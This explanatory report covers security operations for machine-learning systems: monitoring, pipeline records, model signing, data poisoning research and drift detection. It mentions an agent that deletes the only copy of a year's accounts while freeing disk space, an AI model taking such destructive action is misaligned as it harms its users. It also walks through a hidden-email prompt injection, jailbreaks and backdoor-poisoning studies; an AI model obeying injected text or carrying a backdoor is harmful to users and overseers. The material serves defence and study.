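# AI SecOps: applying security operations to machine learning systems

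## What security operations for AI systems means

AI SecOps is the practice of running security operations for systems built on machine learning. Practitioners monitor models in use, investigate anything that looks wrong, stop attacks and failures from spreading, fix the cause, and apply what they learned to the next version. It covers predictive models such as fraud detectors, language models such as chatbots, and agents, which are language models that take actions through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Some practitioners and researchers call it MLSecOps, AISecOps or SecMLOps.

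In this report, AI SecOps means applying security operations to machine learning systems. ISC2's *Jack of More Trades* (2024), a conference report from a membership body for security professionals, calls this "the precise opposite" of applying machine learning to SecOps. The term sometimes also refers to AI tools that help analysts defend ordinary networks, a use that the US standards institute NIST files under "Defend", according to Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks*.

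### The practices it draws on

Security operations, or SecOps, begins once a system is live. Microsoft defines it as maintaining and restoring a system's security "as live adversaries attack it", and divides the work into detecting, responding and recovering. Detection can mean reacting to an alert or searching activity logs for intruders who triggered no alert. Responders first decide whether an alert is a true positive (a real attack) or a false positive, then work out how far the attacker got and what they were after. Recovery restores what the attack damaged, which may be the secrecy of data, its correctness, or the availability of the service. Speed matters at every stage because an intruder can reach more the longer they stay inside.

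Many organisations give this work to a security operations centre, or SOC, which is often separate from the team that runs the service. In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David S explains that the SOC's central tool collects and correlates logs, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are. He also warns that analysts from an outside firm may not know how a given project works. This is probably a bigger problem for AI systems, because an analyst who has never seen a model's normal output has little to compare an alert with.

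DevOps arose from a different conflict, between developers who wanted frequent updates and operators who wanted stability. Companies kept the two groups apart. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the movement to Patrick Debois, who proposed bringing them together in 2008. DevOps relies mainly on an automated pipeline that merges, tests and releases each small change as developers finish it. Releases sped up, but security lagged behind. DevSecOps addresses this by building security checks into every step of writing, testing and releasing software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* gives as examples scanning the source code, scanning the third-party packages that a program depends on, and checking each change against policy.

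DevSecOps tries to keep flaws out of a release, and SecOps deals with attacks on what has already shipped. Not everyone separates the terms this way, though. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) gives "SecOps" as another name for DevSecOps, and a document with SecOps in its title may not cover alerts or incidents.

MLOps applies DevOps practices to machine learning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) defines it as a set of repeatable processes to build, deploy and continuously monitor models, and lists three things to manage, which are the data, the software and the model. MLOps differs from DevOps because of the model, which depends on its training data, may give different outputs for the same input, and can get worse with no change to its code because the world that produces its inputs changes (drift). Teams also rarely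 edit a model as they would a program, and the Alliance notes that they tend to release whole new models instead.

OpenSSF divides the life of a model into nine stages:

1. Planning and design: objectives, likely attacks, choice of controls.
2. Data engineering: collecting, cleaning and preparing data.
3. Experimentation: trying out algorithms and settings.
4. Pipeline development and testing: automating the training and its quality checks.
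5. Continuous integration: merging and testing each change to code or model.
6. Continuous delivery or deployment: packaging the model and putting it into production.
7. Continuous training: retraining as new data arrive.
8. Model serving: answering live requests.
9. Monitoring: tracking behaviour, and triggering retraining or a return to an earlier version.

The stages form a loop, though in practice many run in parallel. SecOps in the strict sense applies mostly to serving and monitoring. Continuous training has no counterpart in ordinary software because it feeds data from live use back into the product. OpenSSF lists frequent retraining among the field's security challenges.

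### An ordinary software flaw goes round the loop

In late 2025, a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages, went through the whole cycle in public. Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on November 29 through the company's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day, according to React's timeline (2025).

The flaw was easy to triage. React Server Components, the part of the library that runs on the server, unpacked data from incoming web requests unsafely, so an attacker could run their own code on the machine without an account. *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, lists the severity as 10 out of 10 on the standard scale.

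By December 1 the developers had a patch, and they began testing it with hosting companies and other open-source projects. Meanwhile, the hosting company Vercel wrote new rules for its web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a site. These rules protected the projects on its servers, but Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* told customers to upgrade at once and not rely on the firewall. A firewall rule catches requests that look like the known attack, whereas the patch removes the flaw that the attack exploits. The developers released the patch on December 3, four days after the report, along with a public identifier for the flaw, its CVE number. Anyone running React could then check their version number to see whether they were vulnerable.

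The review went less smoothly. On December 11 React disclosed further flaws in Server Components, including one that let a crafted request send the server into an infinite loop. The first fix for the loop was incomplete, and React published more patches on January 26, 2026. Fixes to ordinary software don't always hold either. But each attempt addressed a specific fault in the code, triggered by a specific kind of request, and React eventually declared three versions safe (19.0.4, 19.1.5 and 19.2.4).

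### A prompt injection goes round the same loop

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, a language model that can read the inbox, search old messages and send new ones. An attacker emails an employee and hides an instruction at the bottom of the message, in white text on a white background, to find the latest invoices and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of new mail, the model receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the emails as one stream of text, and it acts on the attacker's instruction as if the employee had typed it. This attack is called a prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them instead of its user's instructions.

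The employee may never report the attack, because the summary they got was good. The attack does appear in the telemetry, the records that the running system produces, as a call to the send-mail tool during a job that only needed reading. Ericsson's *MLSecOps*, a white paper from the telecoms manufacturer, recommends dashboards that show model performance, usage statistics, request metadata, and input and output errors. Most of these measures would probably look normal, because the request succeeded. To catch this attack, the team needs a log that links each tool call to the request behind it and to the text the model had just read.

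Triage no longer ends in a plain yes or no, because the model may ignore an email's hidden instruction in one replay and follow it in another. If the attack works one time in twenty, ten replays will all be harmless about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so a few harmless replays do not clear the email. The analyst can instead establish the attack's success rate and its reach: which mailboxes hold a copy of the message, which tools the assistant has, and what it has already sent.

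The closest containment measure to Vercel's firewall rule is a filter that blocks the attacker's wording. It is weaker than the firewall rule because the attacker can rephrase the request or write it in another language. Removing the assistant's send-mail tool works better, as does asking the user to confirm every message to an outside address. Both measures make the assistant less useful while they are in place, and they can't recover the invoices.

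The comparison with conventional security operations is weakest at patching, because no single line of code is at fault. The team can reword the assistant's standing instructions, have a second model screen incoming mail, or retrain the assistant on examples of the attack (adversarial training), which is part of how OpenAI repairs its browser agent. Each of these can lower the attack's success rate, but none is guaranteed to bring it to zero. The team can also permanently narrow the assistant's permissions, which doesn't change the success rate but limits what an attacker can gain.

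Testing a fix is also different for an AI system. React's developers could send the malicious request and check whether the attack still worked on the patched server. The assistant's developers have to run many variants of the email many times and count how often the attack succeeds. If none of 300 independent runs succeeds, they can rule out a success rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those tested. They must also rerun ordinary jobs, because a model retrained to ignore instructions in emails may stop helping with legitimate ones, such as a colleague's request for a form by Friday. Regression tests, rerun on every new version, check that the old failure has not returned and that ordinary jobs still work.

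Releasing a fix can be easier than it was for React. If the vendor hosts the model, replacing it once gives every user the new version, whereas each site's owner had to upgrade React separately. Rollback, the usual remedy when something breaks, helps much less. Ericsson recommends keeping signed copies of each model so that a team can restore a known good state after corruption. That is sound advice against tampering, but earlier versions of the assistant are likely to have the same weakness, so there may be no good state to restore.

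At the review, the team adds the email to its regression tests and works out which record would have revealed the attack sooner. The team cannot close the case as firmly as React's developers could close theirs, because the next attacker will use different words.

### The threats

Prompt injection reaches a model through content it processes during use. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants training data that makes the model behave as the attacker wants, and the effect may not show until long after. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning pipelines, lists poisoned training data among the possible results of a single misconfiguration. The Cloud Security Alliance separately lists data pollution, in which corrupt or biased data get into the training set by accident. An analyst looking at the damaged model may find it hard to tell poisoning from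 pollution.

Manipulated inputs, or adversarial examples, attack a model in use. Zhang and colleagues describe them as subtly modified inputs that look normal to a person but lead the model to a wrong prediction; their test case is a pedestrian detection system. The security vendor Robust Intelligence (2023) mentions a 2022 contest that featured evasions of anti-phishing and facial recognition models. The Cloud Security Alliance also includes prompt injection in this category, but the difference matters to responders. While a manipulated input produces a wrong answer, a prompt injection can make an assistant take a wrong action with its user's permissions.

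OpenSSF describes two forms of model theft. In one, the attacker gets into the server and copies the model file, which a SOC would recognise as a break-in. In the other, the attacker systematically queries the model through its normal interface and builds a replica from the answers. Each query may be valid, so the attacker can look like a customer who uses the model heavily.

A safeguard bypass means getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak, typically a cleverly worded request, is one kind. The attacker is the user, so the response can include closing the user's account, which would make no sense in the email case, where the user was the victim. OpenSSF sorts threats by stage with the help of a 2023 top-ten list from OWASP, a software security foundation. That list has entries for poisoning, manipulated inputs and theft, but none for prompt injection or safeguard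 bypass. OpenSSF chose to focus on classic machine learning, so anyone protecting a chatbot or an agent has to add those two threats.

The borrowed vocabulary fits worst when a model causes harm with no attacker involved. An agent told to free up disk space might delete the only copy of last year's accounts. The user's request was reasonable, and nobody broke in or planted anything. Microsoft's definition assumes a live adversary, so an analyst who followed it strictly would have to mark the alert as a false positive. AI SecOps needs to define an incident more broadly, as an event serious enough to need a response, whether an attacker, a user, an error or the model itself caused it.

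### Where the name comes from

An author writing for the vendor Robust Intelligence credits Eugene Neelou, whom the author calls a colleague, with coining "MLSecOps" in 2017. The variant SecMLOps goes back at least to December 2022, when doctoral student Xinrui Zhang's paper on the idea appeared at a software-quality conference, according to Carleton University's *New Publication* notice. The Ericsson white paper followed in February 2024 and presented MLSecOps as MLOps plus security, with developers, security staff and operators sharing responsibility.

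Two months later, Calefato and colleagues looked for an agreed definition and found none. OpenSSF's guide of August 2025 builds on Ericsson's work. Evans and Shorov (2025), in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, describe it as a collaboration between Dell and Ericsson that extends a telecoms framework to other industries. The Cloud Security Alliance's overview, published the same month, includes the operation of language models and agents in MLOps. It defines terms and surveys threats but makes no recommendations. The fullest academic version is the SecMLOps framework that Zhang and colleagues set out in January 2026.

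These documents use the name SecOps, but most of their content comes from DevSecOps. They give far more advice on building a secure pipeline than on responding to an alert. Calefato and colleagues found only 13 articles with usable advice on MLOps security, most of them technical web articles. Nine recommended monitoring models with metrics and logs, and two recommended preparing for incidents. The framework by Zhang and colleagues lists incident response among the duties of one of its eight roles.

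## Tracking data and models and checking each release

The pipeline controls that make up most of these guides act before anyone uses the model. Some can stop a bad release, while others only record what went into it. Those records matter weeks later, when an analyst needs to trace a strange output to the data, code or earlier model it came from. Without them the analyst can do little, because training combines all the examples into one large set of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights which example caused which behaviour.

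Suppose the team behind the email assistant has collected examples of hidden instructions and wants to release a version that ignores such instructions. They download an open language model, train it further on these examples (fine-tuning), and take the resulting model through the steps below.

### Recording what went in

The team first gives the training data a version number, using a tool such as DVC, which applies version control to datasets. Evans and Shorov advise that no processing step should overwrite the original data, so that a team can go back to it if a cleaning script is faulty. They also recommend assigning every source a trust level and setting separate access controls for trusted and untrusted data. For the assistant, messages that staff wrote as training data would rank above outside emails, and feedback from live users needs its own label because users can manipulate it.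 If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the team can list every model version trained on it.

Automated checks catch missing fields and malformed records. They are worse at judging whether an odd record is an attack or just an unusual real event, and Evans and Shorov recommend consulting someone who knows the subject. Of the 13 articles that Calefato and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only one recommended tracking the origin of data, and one recommended signing models.

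The team then records the data version, code, settings, model architecture and library versions for the training run, usually with an experiment tracker such as MLflow. The team should also record whether an earlier version of the assistant wrote any of the training data. Evans and Shorov warn that a model trained on its predecessors' output can drift in ways that are hard to correct.

The third record is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The most common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. When the React flaw became public, a company with these lists could search them for the affected versions instead of inspecting each application by hand. Software such as Dependency-Track automates the search and raises an alert when someone finds a flaw in a listed package.

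For the assistant, the list should include the datasets and the downloaded base model as well as the software packages. Evans and Shorov find that existing tools fall short on model weights and on the origin of training data, and that CycloneDX needs extensions to represent machine learning workflows properly. The team can record the base model's name, but they usually can't list the data its maker trained it on. If that data contained a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), it could pass into the assistant even if all the team's records were correct.

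### What a signature proves

Once training ends, the team computes a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and signs it. Anyone who receives the model can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for this, which checks both the file and the signer's claimed identity. The tool can also record each signing in a public log, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a signature against that log. OpenSSF has since turned the signature format into a standard, and NVIDIA marks the signed models in its catalogue.

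Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature whenever the model changes hands: when someone uploads it to a public hub, when someone selects it for an application, and before anyone trains it further. The assistant's team should therefore check the base model's signature before fine-tuning it and their own model's signature before deploying it. According to Google, these checks guarantee that users can trust the model, as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

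A valid signature shows that a model file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the model behaves well or is the current version. An honest team with a secure server can train on poisoned data and sign the result, and the signature will be valid. An attacker could pass off last year's vulnerable model, with its genuine signature, as an update, which is why Evans and Shorov recommend version checks too.

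Signing the records as well as the model helps a little more. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk, extended signing to datasets and other files, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, works towards tamper-proof records about models. An attacker who breaks in after the records are signed can't rewrite the history of the training data unnoticed, though the data itself may still be bad.

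During an investigation, the signature mainly helps the analyst rule out causes. If the hash of the running assistant matches the signed one, nobody has tampered with the file since signing, and the analyst can turn to the training data, the base model and the emails the assistant was reading.

### Code in the model file, and faults that scanners miss

Some model file formats hold instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects and for years a common way of saving models, rebuilds an object by following steps in the file. One of those steps can run any command on the computer, so an attacker only needs the victim to load the file. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the supply chain of openly shared models, lists malware in place of a model as one of the risks and reports that attackers have already exploited some of them.

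A signature doesn't protect against malware that the signer put in the model file. The safest option is to accept only formats that store nothing but numbers, such as safetensors. Where that isn't possible, the team can use a model-file scanner such as ModelScan and open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

Ordinary code scanners are a poor substitute. They search source code for patterns known to be dangerous, without running it. Evans and Shorov note that scanners will flag a risky file permission, but a typical set of rules may miss an unsafe way of saving models. Scanners also don't warn when training code fails to put its inputs on a common scale, or when an evaluation script is inadequate. If the assistant's evaluation script tests the model on the same emails it was trained on, the score is worthless, but a scanner won't detect the problem because the code is valid and the fault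 is in the choice of data.

### Tests and the decision to release

The remaining checks run the model itself on variants of the attack and on ordinary tasks. Garak, an open-source tool, probes language models for prompt injection and leaks of private data, and Giskard can automate the regression tests after every retraining. Evans and Shorov add that test data should come from a later period than training data, because testing a model on mail from before its training period makes the test easier than real use.

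A release gate blocks any version whose results miss any of the team's limits. The team sets these limits before seeing any scores, for example a maximum success rate for the attack and a minimum completion rate for ordinary jobs. Evans and Shorov want the person responsible for security testing to sign a pipeline before it goes into production, which lets an investigator see who accepted it.

Someone could still misreport a score, by mistake or on purpose. For safety-critical uses, Evans and Shorov propose running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that outsiders can neither read nor alter. The environment produces a tamper-proof statement linking the exact model, the test data and the score, and the deployment system accepts only models that score above the threshold. The test data stay secret, so nobody can train on them. Evans and Shorov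 concede that the model remains opaque. The method also assumes that the test data cover most of the situations the model will meet. A backdoor violates that assumption because the attacker picks a trigger that the testers are unlikely to try.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

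The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They usually used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

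The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. Gibberish does little damage, but it is easy to measure with perplexity, a score that is higher for text that is harder to predict. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

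Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. If the attacker had needed the same share in both, poisoning the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents (250 × 260/12, where 260 and 12 are the sizes of the training sets in billions of tokens). The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in smaller experiments. One planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Another poisoned the fine-tuning data of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

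This makes spot checks unreliable. If the largest model's text consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

It is less clear how far the result applies to real products. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the attack aimed to produce gibberish, not steal data, and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

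Later studies disagree about whether the effects of poisoning survive further training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a further stage of training on clean data switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much planted text shifted models' preferences and how much of the shift remained after instruction tuning. Larger models kept less of it: the smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40%, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behaviour planted in early training survived clean later training, more often in larger models, and that ordinary capability tests did not detect it.

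The studies planted different behaviours, so their results may all be correct. Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text, so their result doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow. Still, the assistant's team can't count on fine-tuning to clean a poisoned base model.

Poisoned data can also damage a model without a trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much general quality falls as the share of corrupted text rises, and does not cover backdoors. A release test is more likely to catch this kind of damage than a backdoor, because the damage shows up on ordinary inputs.

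### Testing the SecMLOps framework

A team can also change how it trains a model so that bad data and manipulated inputs do less harm. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their pedestrian detector and presented the results as validation of their whole SecMLOps framework.

They used a public set of street scenes from 27 German cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. One attack corrupted about 10% of the training labels. Two others made small changes to the images that the finished model had to read. Against these the researchers combined four defences: pasting patches of training images into one another, stopping training early, adversarial training, and distillation, which transfers what one model has learned to another. The score is the share of pedestrians the detector misses, averaged over nine settings that allow different numbers of false alarms. These are the results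 for pedestrians who were reasonably large and mostly in view:

| Attack | Missed, no defences | Missed, four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Corrupted training labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Altered images, one-step method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Altered images, step-by-step method | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Both kinds of altered image | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences clearly work against these attacks, but they make the detector miss slightly more people when nobody is attacking it and increase the time it takes to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. The increase in missed people may be larger than the table shows. In a separate comparison, the miss rate rose from 11.3% with no defence to 16.35% with adversarial training, and to 23.65% when Zhang and colleagues doubled the training's strength. It's also unclear how much combining all four defences adds, since early stopping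 and adversarial training sometimes did as well or better.

The experiments don't involve the eight job roles, security policies, staged releases and incident plans that make up most of SecMLOps, so they don't test the framework itself. Testing it would require comparing teams that work this way with teams that don't, or counting one team's incidents before and after the change. The researchers also tuned the defences against attacks they had chosen themselves, which a real team can't do. Their results are good evidence for four training defences on one detector, but they only illustrate the framework, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call the detector a "demonstrative example".

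### Retraining gives a similar model, not the same one

An investigator who doubts the records might repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model, but Evans and Shorov consider an identical result unlikely for machine learning pipelines. Ordinary software can be checked by rebuilding it, because the same source code and tools can produce an identical file with an identical hash.

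A team can remove some of the variation between training runs by saving and reusing the random seed, which sets the starting numbers and the order in which the data is shuffled. Rounding is harder to control. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers at once, in an order that can differ between runs, and the tiny differences can build up over a long training run. Libraries also change between runs unless the team has kept a copy of the whole environment.

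The retrained model will therefore usually have a different hash even when nothing is wrong. Evans and Shorov suggest tests for "approximate" reproduction, with a signed reference model from the experimental stage to compare against. Suppose the assistant completes 95% of its ordinary jobs and the team checks the original and retrained versions on separate samples of 1,000 jobs each. Chance alone could produce a gap of about two percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019), so a drop to 90% would need an explanation. A close match is evidence that the records are accurate, but it doesn't show that the data is clean, because retraining on the same poisoned documents would probably plant the same backdoor.

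That calculation covers only chance variation from sampling. To measure how much training itself varies, the team has to train several models from the same inputs and compare them, as Souly and colleagues did with three seeds. This might take an afternoon for a small fraud detector, but it is usually too expensive for a large language model, so the team has to set its tolerance from a single run.

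## Detecting changes in a model's inputs and outputs

Release checks use data that the team already has. Once in service, a model receives data nobody has looked at, and it doesn't crash if that data is unlike its training data. For example, a fraud detector that scores how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent will score every payment, including kinds that were absent from its training data, and nothing about a wrong score distinguishes it from an accurate one. Teams usually detect these problems with statistical monitoring. It suits predictive models, which have a fixed set of inputs that a program can count. Free text is harder to count, so teams monitor language models with other tools, such as classifiers run on the conversations.

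### What to log, and what to compare it with

For each payment, the bank logs the inputs (amount, type of shop, country, age of the account), the score, the decision to allow or block, the time and the model version. Later it adds the correct answer, fraud or genuine, as a label. The label mostly depends on whether the customer complains.

A monitoring program then compares a recent window of records, such as yesterday's payments, with a baseline, which is usually the training data or the first weeks after release. It measures how far the recent values of each input and of the score are from their baseline values, and raises an alert when the distance exceeds a threshold the team set in advance. Where labels exist, it can also track the error rate. If the baseline comes from the first weeks after release and fraudsters were already active then, the program will treat payments like theirs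 as normal.

### Two kinds of drift

Virtual drift is a change in p(X), the distribution of the inputs, and real drift is a change in p(y|X), the probability that each answer is correct given the inputs (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*). Both can happen at once.

People make more large purchases in December. If a large purchase is no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in June, the change is virtual drift, and the fraud detector may still work well. Suppose instead that criminals start testing stolen cards with small grocery purchases, which used to be safe. The correct answer for the same inputs has changed, so the detector gets them wrong, even if the overall mix of purchases hardly changes.

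The right response to drift depends on whether it is real or virtual. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared responses on small synthetic data streams. After real drift, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one stream and from 87% to 92% on another. After virtual drift, retraining used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes harmless drift in real-world fraud data, where the inputs shifted over time but a model trained on the earliest period did not perform measurably worse in later ones.

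### The population stability index

Banks have monitored credit-scoring models this way for years, and their most common measure is the population stability index, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The team sorts the values of one input into bins and works out each bin's share of the total. If p is a bin's share in the baseline and q its share in the live data, then

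index = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. The logarithm gives more weight to changes in small bins. A bin that grows from 1% to 2% adds about 0.007 to the index, roughly 35 times as much as one that grows from 50% to 51%. If a bin is empty in one of the two data sets, the index is infinite, and the team has to merge bins or choose new ones.

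By a rule of thumb from the credit-scoring author Edward Lewis, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Many financial firms use 0.2 as their alert threshold. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that such thresholds come from habit and have no known error rates.

Suppose the bank sorts payments into small, medium and large, and the mix changes over two months:

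| | Small | Medium | Large | Index against the previous row | Index against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Month 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Month 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.058 | 0.24 |

For month 1, the small payments contribute (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.022, the medium ones contribute nothing, and the large ones contribute (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.2) ≈ 0.041.

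With an alert line of 0.1, a bank that retrains every month and resets the baseline each time never gets an alert, even though the share of large payments has doubled, while a bank that keeps the original baseline gets one in month 2. (With a line of 0.25, neither would.) Resetting is reasonable because the retrained model has learned from the newer payments, and a fixed baseline will eventually raise an alert every month. But resetting could also let an attacker move the inputs a long way in small steps without ever crossing the line. Zhang and colleagues include "drift exploitation" in their list of threats. It seems safest to compare new data with both baselines, and to accept a new long-term baseline only after someone has found out why the data moved.

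### False alarms from chance

The index is not adjusted for the number of payments used to calculate it. Even if nothing has changed, a small sample will differ from the baseline by chance. With k bins, a large baseline and m live records, chance alone produces an average index of about (k − 1) / m. With ten bins and 50 records, the average is 0.18, just under the common alert threshold of 0.2.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift, using ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, about 12 days with 150, 1.6 days with 200, and none with 300 or more. Singh's other results are less convincing. A statistical test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but the three tests averaged well under one. Singh also concludes that a stricter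 significance threshold reduced the tests' false alarms, but the counts in the tables are the same with and without it.

Random variation in the data can also hide a change. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change large enough to put the population stability index at about 0.25, but the index was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated data sets.

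Significance tests allow for sample size, but on large samples they flag trivial changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Du Pisanie and colleagues applied it to 100,000 customers whose share of men had risen from 50% to 50.5%. No bank would rebuild a model over so small a change, but the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.15%, which is statistically significant by the usual standards.

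### Waiting for the labels

Real drift shows up as errors, which the bank can't count until it has labels. Solozobov calls this wait a "blind period" and notes that card fraud takes days or weeks to come to light, while clinical outcomes can take months or years. For loans, du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of waiting 12 months to see who defaults.

During this period the team has only the inputs and the scores. If real drift occurs while the mix of inputs stays the same, the team can't detect it from the scores. The model computes each score from the inputs, so the mix of scores stays the same too.

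Solozobov's experiment used 590,540 online payments over 182 days, with the first 30-day window as the baseline and five later windows to monitor. The monitors tracked the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 inputs. They detected a change in all five windows when Solozobov added noise to three inputs. They detected none in any window when Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the frauds as genuine. Under that relabelling, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its fraud alerts that were right with the share of frauds it caught, fell from 0.16 to 0.01.

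The second result was certain in advance because the monitors don't use the labels, so it illustrates the blind spot more than it measures it. The first result is probably too optimistic. Solozobov counted a detection whenever the readings differed from those for a noise-free copy of the same window, and a bank would have no such copy of its own data. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) is a somewhat harder test. It gradually weakened a cause-and-effect link between two variables in generated data. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but three families of monitor gave no reliable alarm.

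A monitor that uses labels can detect real drift, but it does so late. Oda's monitor needed 1,300 samples when labels arrived at once, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. A bank that handles 100,000 payments a day and waits 30 days for labels would process three million payments before the first evidence of drift arrived.

The bank has three partial remedies. It can extrapolate from customers who report fraud within days, as long as people keep reporting at the same speed. It can also run a second model, trained differently, and look for payments on which the two disagree. Solozobov proposes both methods but did not test them. The third method is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. This works only while that confidence matches the model's actual accuracy, and real drift can make the model wrong without making it less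 confident.

### Experiments comparing detectors

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) evaluated change detectors on two standard sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs. It altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images with noise, rotations, missing classes or adversarial changes. Each detector was then run on between 10 and 10,000 test images to test, at the 5% significance level, whether they differed from the originals.

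The best method overall applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the classifier's output scores rather than to the images. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54% of the mildest shifts. The tests also found a difference between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, where the sixes slant slightly differently, but this difference did not harm the classifier's performance.

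Rabanser and colleagues compared fixed batches of data, whereas a bank has a stream. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on streams made from seven real data sets. They shuffled each data set to remove any drift it already had, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each data set and type of change. They tuned each detector on the other six data sets and ranked the detectors by F1 score, this time for drift alarms. These are some of the average ranks for abrupt changes, where 1 is best and 14 worst:

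| Detector | What it watches | Inputs reordered | High values removed | One class made rarer | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Page–Hinkley | Errors | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 10.1 |

ABCD(X) ranked first on every data set when the researchers swapped inputs and close to last when they swapped labels. It also did badly when they removed every record with a high value of one input, so a detector that monitors inputs can miss some input changes as well as label changes. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors to find.

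Despite its results here, SEED may not be the best choice in practice, because every detector that watches errors in this experiment got the correct label straight after each prediction. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, and a bank's main difficulty is that labels arrive late. The ranks also don't show how many changes the best detector missed.

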